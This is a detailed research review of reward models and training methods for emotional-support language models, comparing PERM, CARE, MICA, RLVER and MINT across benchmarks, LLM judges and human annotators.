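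The form of the reward matters even when the preference data stay the same. In *Echo-N1*, training with WorldPM made replies grow longer and longer, while a judge that learned from the same pairs but compared each reply with a reference avoided this. Giving WorldPM a reference reply delayed this growth from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and converting its probabilities to a win or loss also delayed it. None of these changes involved psychology, so a psychology-grounded reward that uses a written rubric could beat a single-number reward because of its form, whatever the rubric is about.

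PERM also scores the analysis that the policy writes before its reply, and the general reward model may never have received that analysis. Without the resonation grade, which covers the analysis, PERM scored 62.3, the same as the general reward model, and each of its seven separate scores was within 0.4 points of the general model's. This version still used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, detailed rubrics for expression and reception, the harmonic mean and the bystander grade. So neither a stronger judge nor written rubrics can fully explain PERM's lead, which appears only when the judge also grades the analysis.

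Wang and colleagues report holding the number of training samples equal across methods and, for reinforcement learning, the length penalty. They don't mention whether every prompt asked for an analysis like the one PERM's policy wrote before replying. If the general reward model's policy replied directly, part of PERM's lead could come from thinking before writing. RLVER's policies also scored higher when they reasoned first, although the seeker rewarded the same things.

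### Two attempts to isolate the psychology

Two experiments come closer to varying only the psychological grounding, though neither was designed to do so. In one, Zhou and colleagues gave three LLM judges reference material on cognitive behavioral therapy and changed nothing else.

| Judge | No help | With CBT reference material | With two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 85.8% | 82.7% |
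| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 80.4% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.1% | 69.5% | 62.2% |

The worked examples serve as a control for prompt length, since they also made the prompt longer but lowered accuracy every time. Psychological content therefore seems to help judges, by about 2 points for the better ones and 4 for the weakest. These gains are much smaller than the leads reported for PsyCoPref. The content also covered how one therapy proceeds and was applied to cases of that therapy, so the gains are little evidence that a theory of empathy would help with ordinary conversation.

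In the other experiment, Huang and colleagues also trained a version of CARE's rubric generator on human preferences alone, without the theory-based example rubrics. The figures show how often each version's rubrics scored the annotators' preferred reply higher in 166 new pairs.

| Training of the rubric generator | Preferred reply scores higher |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Theory-based examples only | 47.6% |
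| Human preferences only | 53.3% |
| Both, without a bonus for matching the preferred reply's kind of empathy | 56.4% |
| Both, with the bonus | 59.4% |

The theory-based examples didn't help on their own but seem to have made the preference training work better. The generator may have learned how to lay out a rubric from the examples and what to put in it from the preferences. But the 6-point difference between the third and last rows is only about ten pairs, so it could be luck. The theory is also present in every row, since even the untrained generator had to organize its rubric by cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. Huang and colleagues didn't test a generator that could choose its own headings.

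### Whether experts would choose different replies

A simpler way to test grounding by expert judgment would be to have experts and lay people label the same pairs, then train one reward model on each group's labels. No one appears to have done this, but several studies have had both groups judge the same replies.

Experts and crowdworkers disagree a good deal. Kumar and colleagues report that in 48 percent of the conversations where experts found the supporter dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. Using EPITOME, crowdworkers gave the top mark for interpretations to half of the replies, while experts gave it to a fifth. In one conversation, the supporter asked whether the seeker had anyone in their life to reach out to. The experts considered this a weak exploration that pushed the work of support back onto the seeker, but the crowdworker gave it full marks.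 Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement, so hiring more crowdworkers wouldn't fix the problem.

However, some of this disagreement would disappear once the scores are converted to preference pairs. If an expert gives two replies 2 and 3 and a generous crowdworker gives them 4 and 5, both produce the same pair. Labels change only when the two groups rank the replies differently. A crowdworker who reads a dismissive remark as validation could reverse a pair, whereas one who gives top scores too freely mostly creates ties, which shrink the dataset without training the reward model on wrong preferences.

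Users and therapists can agree on broad differences in quality. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) had users and licensed therapists rate answers by therapists and by language models, and both groups rated the models' answers higher. However, 76 percent of the users would still rather ask a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend language models to patients for general information. Expert labels probably matter most when two replies are close in quality. PsyCoPref's one-point rule excludes those pairs, which may be why strong general models do so well on it.

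The design of *What Users Cannot See* (2026) could be used to answer this question on a small scale. A language model answered 30 posts from people seeking help, once in its default manner, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Lay people judged the 90 replies on nine dimensions and rated how helpful and desirable each was. Clinically trained raters judged 60 of the same replies with the original rubric, from which the lay version was adapted, and LLM judges also scored them. This is far too little data to train a reward model, but scoring the replies with existing reward models would show whether general models agree more with the lay ratings and grounded models more with the clinical ones.

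### The missing control

The decisive experiment for PERM is easy to specify because half of it has already been run. The table groups the known EQ-Bench3 scores by scorer and by whether the analysis is rewarded. This grouping rests on the assumptions that the general reward model scored only replies and that the faulty expression prompt in PERM's appendix is a misprint.

| Scorer | Scores the reply only | Scores the analysis and the reply |
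|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 62.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini with PERM's rubrics | 62.3 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with an equally detailed generic rubric | Not tested | Not tested |

The bottom right cell is the important one. Its rubric would be as long as PERM's, with three parts, five described grades for each part and the same harmonic mean, but it would use no psychology. It might ask whether the analysis gets the facts right and covers everything the user mentioned, whether the reply is clear, and whether the user could act on it. Every policy would use the same prompt, messages and judge. If the policy trained with this rubric also scored about 66, PERM's lead would come from grading the policy's thinking, and any careful rubric would work. If it stayed near 62, the lead would come from the psychological theory.

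Wang and colleagues already have most of such a rubric in PERM's bystander prompt, which contains no psychology and includes an instruction not to raise the score for emotional expressiveness alone. But they don't report training a policy on that prompt's scores alone.

It would be hard to keep a rubric generic, because anyone judging an analysis of a distressed person's message will soon want to know what the person feels and why, which is most of what PERM's resonation rubric covers. One solution is to have people who don't know the empathy literature write the generic rubric. Another is to add a policy trained on a rival theory, such as Burleson's scale of person-centered messages. If both theories and the layperson's rubric produced the same gain, Barrett-Lennard's cycle would be one good checklist among several.

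The experiment would also need repeated runs. If scores vary by 1.5 points from run to run, nine runs per cell would make a 2-point difference nearly three times its standard error. If each run needed the same resources as PERM's original training, the 54 runs across six cells would take roughly 1,300 GPU hours and $1,600 in judge fees at most. A test with people would need to be several times larger than Wang's. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference reliably takes about 200 independent verdicts, and Wang's comparison on everyday messages probably had 18.

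## Do the gains hold in long conversations, under other judges and with people?

None of the direct comparisons followed a seeker through a long conversation, and most relied on one judge. Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on both points. They compared CARE with PERM, Kardia-R1, RLVER and MICA, testing all five on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used EQ-Bench3, SentientBench and EMPA; in the last two, a simulated seeker continues the conversation.

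### Five rewards under three judges

Each cell gives the scores from three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, in that order. CARE appears twice because Huang and colleagues used its reward in two existing training setups.

| Training | SentientBench | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 / 7.6 / 31.9 | 42.5 / 43.4 / 32.1 | 15.4 / 16.0 / 23.0 |
| PERM | 9.6 / 9.3 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 47.1 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 14.5 / 17.3 |
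| Kardia-R1 | 25.5 / 26.7 / 63.5 | 28.8 / 24.0 / 24.2 | 11.4 / 12.7 / 11.8 |
| RLVER | 46.5 / 53.1 / 65.0 | 44.2 / 44.0 / 32.0 | 26.1 / 14.7 / 19.2 |
| MICA | 79.0 / 83.5 / 82.5 | 51.5 / 51.9 / 35.1 | 52.1 / 28.1 / 25.4 |
| CARE in MICA's setup | 87.4 / 97.8 / 94.8 | 57.5 / 58.8 / 37.6 | 94.8 / 81.2 / 36.7 |
| CARE in RLVER's setup | 91.4 / 98.9 / 96.5 | 55.9 / 59.6 / 37.7 | 95.8 / 83.5 / 38.4 |

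PERM's gain on EQ-Bench3 is real, but its size depends on the judge. It is 6.5 points with DeepSeek, the same as in PERM's own paper, 3.7 with Gemini and 2.8 with GPT-5.5. In long conversations judged by DeepSeek, PERM made almost no difference, scoring 9.6 on SentientBench compared with 9.1 for the untrained model. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, it scored below the untrained model on both SentientBench and EMPA. The SentientBench drop is several times the variation between runs, but the EMPA drop could be partly due to chance.

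The most likely reason is that PERM trained its policy only on opening messages, so the policy never had to respond to a seeker's answer. Its long replies would probably also become tiresome by the tenth turn.

Kardia-R1, by contrast, improved on SentientBench with every judge but lost between 8 and 19 points on EQ-Bench3. DeepSeek's separate marks for warmth stayed about the same, at 9.6 out of 20, while its marks for depth of insight fell from 9.4 to 6.0. Apparently a model can become less perceptive and still please a simulated seeker. Kardia-R1 also endorses people at fault more readily, which would suit some of SentientBench's seekers.

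On EMPA, none of PERM, Kardia-R1 and RLVER beat the untrained model when Gemini or GPT-5.5 was the judge. RLVER showed a clear gain only when a DeepSeek model was the judge, and an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, had simulated the seeker during RLVER's training.

MICA and CARE both beat the untrained model in every column, and CARE always scored highest. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. In RLVER's setup, CARE gained 80 points on EMPA with DeepSeek as the judge, 68 with Gemini and 15 with GPT-5.5. Success rates can also differ when average scores are similar. MICA averaged about 83 on SentientBench with both Gemini and GPT-5.5, but 68 percent of its conversations counted as successes with Gemini and only 6 percent with GPT-5.5.

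Huang and colleagues ran this comparison and their own method, CARE, scored highest, so it matters how they implemented the other methods. They trained their own version of MICA, which scored 28.1 on EMPA with Gemini as the judge. Zhang and colleagues had reported 58.2 for the original with the same judge. The untrained model scored almost the same in both papers, so the retrained version was probably weaker than the original. CARE's lead over MICA would shrink from 55 points to 25 if measured against the original's score.

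CARE's EMPA scores also look too high compared with its EQ-Bench3 scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.7 on EMPA in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so CARE brought a 7-billion-parameter model within about 7 points of it. On EQ-Bench3, with DeepSeek as the judge, the CARE model trails Gemini by 27 points. It has probably learned something that works mainly in conversations with simulated seekers. GPT-5.5 rated it more insightful than the untrained model but less warm (7.8 out of 20 against 9.7).

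### What the training shares with the tests

A test can flatter a policy if it resembles the training. Using a new judge removes one resemblance and may leave several others.

Wang and colleagues tested RLVER with the same model playing the seeker as in training, and the best policy scored 66 points above the untrained model. When Huang and colleagues re-tested RLVER with a different seeker, the lead was between 33 and 46 points, so roughly half to 70 percent of the gain remained. If they re-tested a weaker version of RLVER, the true share is higher. The loss is substantial, but the policy had clearly learned more than how to score well with one seeker model.

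MICA's training overlaps with the benchmark, since both its simulated seekers and its reward come from EMPA. Replacing the judge during training made little difference, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests why. When three judges scored the same conversations, they gave different absolute rewards but agreed fairly well on the direction in which each reply moved the seeker (a cosine similarity of at least 0.78, where 1 means the same direction). MICA learns by comparing turns with one another, so a judge that scores every turn too high has little effect on training, though it can change a final score considerably.

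CARE's training appears to overlap less with its tests, and its lead doesn't depend on a DeepSeek judge. The version trained in RLVER's setup, without EMPA's seekers, scored slightly higher on EMPA than the version trained with them. EMPA also allows up to 45 turns, whereas CARE's training conversations stopped at eight. These are good signs that the gains carry over to unfamiliar simulated seekers and longer conversations.

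CARE's training still overlaps with EMPA because it rewards the same three kinds of empathy that EMPA measures, using definitions that Huang and colleagues took from EMPA's designers. Every judge on EMPA applies those criteria, whichever company made it. EQ-Bench3 uses different criteria, and there the better version of CARE beat MICA by 6.1, 7.7 and 2.6 points. Those modest leads are probably a fairer estimate of what CARE adds than the much larger ones on EMPA.

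The benchmarks also assume that simulated seekers behave enough like real ones. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), experts compared several simulators and preferred the paper's own in 69.5 percent of comparisons on average. The simulated seekers from *ESC-Judge* tended to explain their problems in a structured or wordy way, while real people are often unsure what is wrong. A policy trained only with articulate seekers gets little exposure to people who can't easily explain their problems.

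Another problem is that a reward can change how long conversations last. As Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to later gains in MICA's training, EMPA conversations grew from about 27 turns to 32 on average, and the number of scenarios passed varied less between runs. The extra turns may reflect patience or a mild tendency to keep people talking.

### Tactics that return every turn

A score for a whole conversation can miss repetition within it. In April 2026, Zhan and colleagues introduced tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one supporter turn appears again in the next. Their program tagged each sentence using the ten tactics from the research on templated replies.

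They compared 322 emotional support conversations between people and language models with 50 in which a human was the supporter.

| Supporter | Stickiness |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.50 |

The models, all now old, repeated a tactic about half the time, nearly twice as often as people did. Their neighboring turns were about as similar in meaning as people's (0.86 and 0.87 on a standard measure), so the models weren't simply repeating their sentences. A model can use validation twice in different words, saying "that sounds exhausting" in one turn and "anyone would feel worn down" in the next.

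Part of the difference comes from how many tactics each supporter uses per turn. If a reply used five of the ten tactics, chosen at random, a tactic from the previous turn would have a 50 percent chance of returning. With two tactics per reply, the chance would be 20 percent. But Zhan and colleagues also measured how often a tactic appears when the previous turn did not contain it. Whether the previous turn contained the tactic made little difference for humans but a large difference for models, so the models' repetition is not just a side effect of using more tactics per reply.

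Whether repetition is bad depends on the tactic. In one of the human conversations, a supporter asks a burned-out employee questions for five turns in a row, about the new job, then home, then whether the employee has talked to anyone. Under the measure, this counts as repetition, though a counsellor might call it exploring the problem.

The evidence that users mind stickiness is weak. In 69 conversations from SENSE-7, users were less willing to use stickier agents again (rank correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). But Zhan and colleagues tested eight such correlations, and this was the only significant one. It would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

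### A reward for changing tactics

Their method, MINT, adds a reward for changing tactics to a reward for quality. The quality score comes from a reward model trained on PsyCoPref. For the other part, a program counts the tactics in the new reply and in the previous supporter turn, and turns each count into a share:

share of a tactic = (sentences using it + 0.1) / (total over all ten tactics + 1)

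The 0.1 prevents any share from being zero. The change between the two turns is then a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another:

change = sum over the ten tactics of new share × log(new share / old share)

Zhan and colleagues cap the result at 5. Suppose the last reply to Emily had two validating sentences and one piece of advice. Validation then has a share of 2.1/4, or 0.525, advice has 0.275, and the other eight tactics have 0.025 each. Another reply with the same mix would score 0 for change. A reply with two questions and a validating sentence would score 1.36, and one with two questions and a paraphrase would score 2.12.

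Before adding the two rewards, the program rescales each of them so that the worst candidate in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. With three candidates and invented quality scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate's sentences | Change, rescaled | Quality, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two validating, one advising | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two questioning, one validating | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
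| Two questioning, one paraphrasing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The reply that keeps some validation and adds questions wins. A policy can't do well by changing tactics for the sake of it if quality suffers enough. (Real groups have eight candidates, and a reply longer than 200 tokens loses reward in proportion to its length.)

The reward has a loophole because it compares each turn only with the previous one. A policy could alternate between validating and advising in one turn and questioning and paraphrasing in the next, and get credit for novelty every time.

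### What MINT changed

Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and had an LLM judge score their replies on the six Lend an Ear questions, combined into one empathy score from 1 to 5. The last column is the average number of tactics in a reply divided by ten. This is roughly the stickiness expected from a model that picks its tactics at random each turn.

| Supporter | Words | Empathy | Tactics per reply | Stickiness | Expected by chance |
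|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 21 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1.7B, untrained | 70 | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 1.7B, PsyCoPref reward | 199 | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1.7B, plus change between turns | 171 | 4.54 | 5.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B, plus variety within a turn | 241 | 3.56 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4B, untrained | 75 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 4B, PsyCoPref reward | 205 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
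| 4B, plus change between turns | 170 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 4B, plus variety within a turn | 197 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The judge rated the smaller model as more empathetic after training with the PsyCoPref reward, but the model's replies also became nearly three times as long and more repetitive. Its stickiness of 0.65 is almost exactly what chance would produce for replies with that many tactics. The reward therefore probably taught the model to use most of the tactics in every reply rather than to repeat particular ones, so a seeker would get a similarly crowded reply each turn.

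Rewarding change brought the smaller model's stickiness back to 0.51, where it had been before training. The larger model's stickiness fell to 0.42, which is below chance, so it had learned to avoid repeating what it had just done. Both models gave much less unsolicited advice than before training.

The paper's main result is a 25.3 percent improvement in empathy over the untrained models. Nearly all of it came from the PsyCoPref reward, which contributed 0.82 points of the smaller model's 0.94-point gain and 0.87 of the larger model's 0.92. This supports using counselling standards as a reward. Zhan and colleagues didn't compare them with a general reward model, but they report that an LLM judge with an empathy prompt worked less well than PsyCoPref as the quality reward.

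Training may be unnecessary if the only goal is to vary tactics. When the prompt listed the tactics of earlier turns and asked for new ones, stickiness fell to 0.40 in both untrained models, lower than MINT achieved. Their empathy scores rose only slightly, to 3.89 and 3.78. An existing method that rewards less predictable wording left stickiness at 0.63 and 0.57, which fits the finding that models repeat tactics without repeating sentences.

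When variety within a turn was rewarded, the policy used nearly nine of the ten tactics in every reply, and its empathy score fell below the untrained model's. One of the ten tactics is self-disclosure, so the policy could get full credit only by talking about itself. The larger model's score for shifting the focus to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5. Rewarding both kinds of variety together gave empathy scores of 4.25 and 4.08, worse than with the PsyCoPref reward alone.

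In all of these tests, the model received the original human conversation up to each turn and wrote the next reply. It never saw its own earlier replies, and no seeker answered it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the variety would last once the model's own replies began to shape the conversation.

### Why people scored 2.90

The human supporters got the lowest empathy score in the table, well below that of an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters. The low score may be partly fair, because some of them dismissed the partner's feelings in the four minutes they had. They scored 2.29 for dismissing emotions, where 1 is best and the trained models were close to 1.

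The scoring also works against short turns. Lend an Ear's questions originally covered a whole conversation, but Zhan and colleagues applied them to each turn separately. A person who asks a question in one turn and validates in the next loses marks in both turns for what each one lacks, so the highest-scoring strategy is to validate, paraphrase and ask in every reply. This penalizes spreading tactics over several turns, which is much the same behavior that MINT tries to encourage.

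In one example, a burned-out employee says it is hard to open up when "I'm not even sure what I need." The human supporter answers, "Okay...let's keep talking and try to figure out what you need." The smaller model trained on the PsyCoPref reward tells the employee that their voice matters, praises their bravery, asks several questions and adds, "You're doing better than you think." The model's longer reply meets more criteria for a supportive response, but it responds less directly to what the employee has just said.

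Length alone doesn't earn a high score, since the longest replies in the table have one of the lowest scores. The judge's scores agreed with experts' about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But that check used the human supporters' short turns, with scores averaged over each conversation, so it can't show whether experts would also give 4.5 to 170-word replies.

### When LLM judges match clinicians

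*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on replies written by models. For each of 1,000 messages, three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated ten replies, nine from language models and one from a human. They scored each reply on seven qualities using a 5-point scale. This makes 70,000 ratings per judge and gives the dataset its name, MentalAlign-70k.

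Consistency in the table is an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if a judge's scores and the experts' scores differed between models by the same amounts, even if the judge scored every model higher. Inflation is the judge's average score minus the experts'. The ranges cover the four judges.

| Quality | Consistency | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
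| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to 0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

The inflation for empathy would do limited harm in GRPO, because adding 0.7 to every score leaves the comparisons within a group unchanged. But the judges' average empathy ratings were between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5, so many replies must have tied at the maximum score, leaving GRPO little to learn from.

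The high consistency for empathy is limited evidence that a judge would work well as a reward. The estimates are imprecise because so few models were compared, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.91 has a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Consistency also measures how well judges compare models after averaging 1,000 replies from each, whereas a reward has to compare individual replies to the same message, which is much harder. Based on the reported squared errors, a judge's rating of a single reply would typically be off by about 0.9 points, even after correcting for the judge's average inflation. The experts' average empathy ratings for the best and worst models were only about 1 point apart. Some of the 0.9-point error must come from variation in the experts' own ratings.

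Consistency on safety was low partly because the experts gave all nine models between 4.46 and 4.96, leaving little difference for a judge to detect. But a reward for emotional support has to catch the rare dangerous reply, and these results are poor evidence that LLM judges can. GPT-4o, which labeled PsyCoPref's pairs, had a consistency of 0.48 on safety.

Badawi and colleagues used single messages only. Nobody knows from this dataset whether judges get better or worse as a conversation goes on.

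### What human annotators chose

Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to compare CARE, MICA and RLVER. Each annotator saw 30 conversations from a pool of 50, with one new, unlabeled reply from each model in random order. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent and MICA's 23.9 percent.

CARE's large lead is the best evidence from human judges for any of these methods. But CARE had an advantage, because its rubric generator was trained on human preferences about replies in the same collection of conversations, though not the ones judged here. The study didn't include PERM or the untrained model, so it doesn't show how human judges would have rated them.

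People chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although with DeepSeek as the judge, MICA had scored 32 points higher than RLVER on SentientBench and twice as high on EMPA. The annotators read only one reply at the end of each conversation, so they may have missed an advantage that builds up over many turns. The simulated seekers may also have responded to something that people don't value.

Judging whole conversations would help, but these evaluations usually still have no human seeker. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), for example, GPT-5 played the seeker in 50 scenarios with each of three systems. Annotators ranked the conversations for qualities such as comforting, and preferred systems that could use several strategies in one turn. Because the annotators only read conversations between two language models, their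 rankings don't directly show whether the systems would comfort a person seeking support.

### Conversations with real seekers

No one appears to have published a trial in which people discussed their own problems with a model trained on a psychology-grounded reward and compared it with one trained on a general reward. The closest is the study by Hong and colleagues, but its 15 participants discussed problems picked from a dataset, and the reward came from seekers' ratings rather than a theory or counselling standards.

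Zhan and colleagues say they did not run a live test because participants would have to share distressing experiences with an experimental system, and researchers would need to offer access to human support, a way to stop and a debriefing. Those are good reasons for care with people in crisis, but they apply less to somebody annoyed with a colleague. A study designed like SENSE-7, whose participants rated replies to their own troubles, could compare a model trained with PERM or CARE with one trained on a general reward model.
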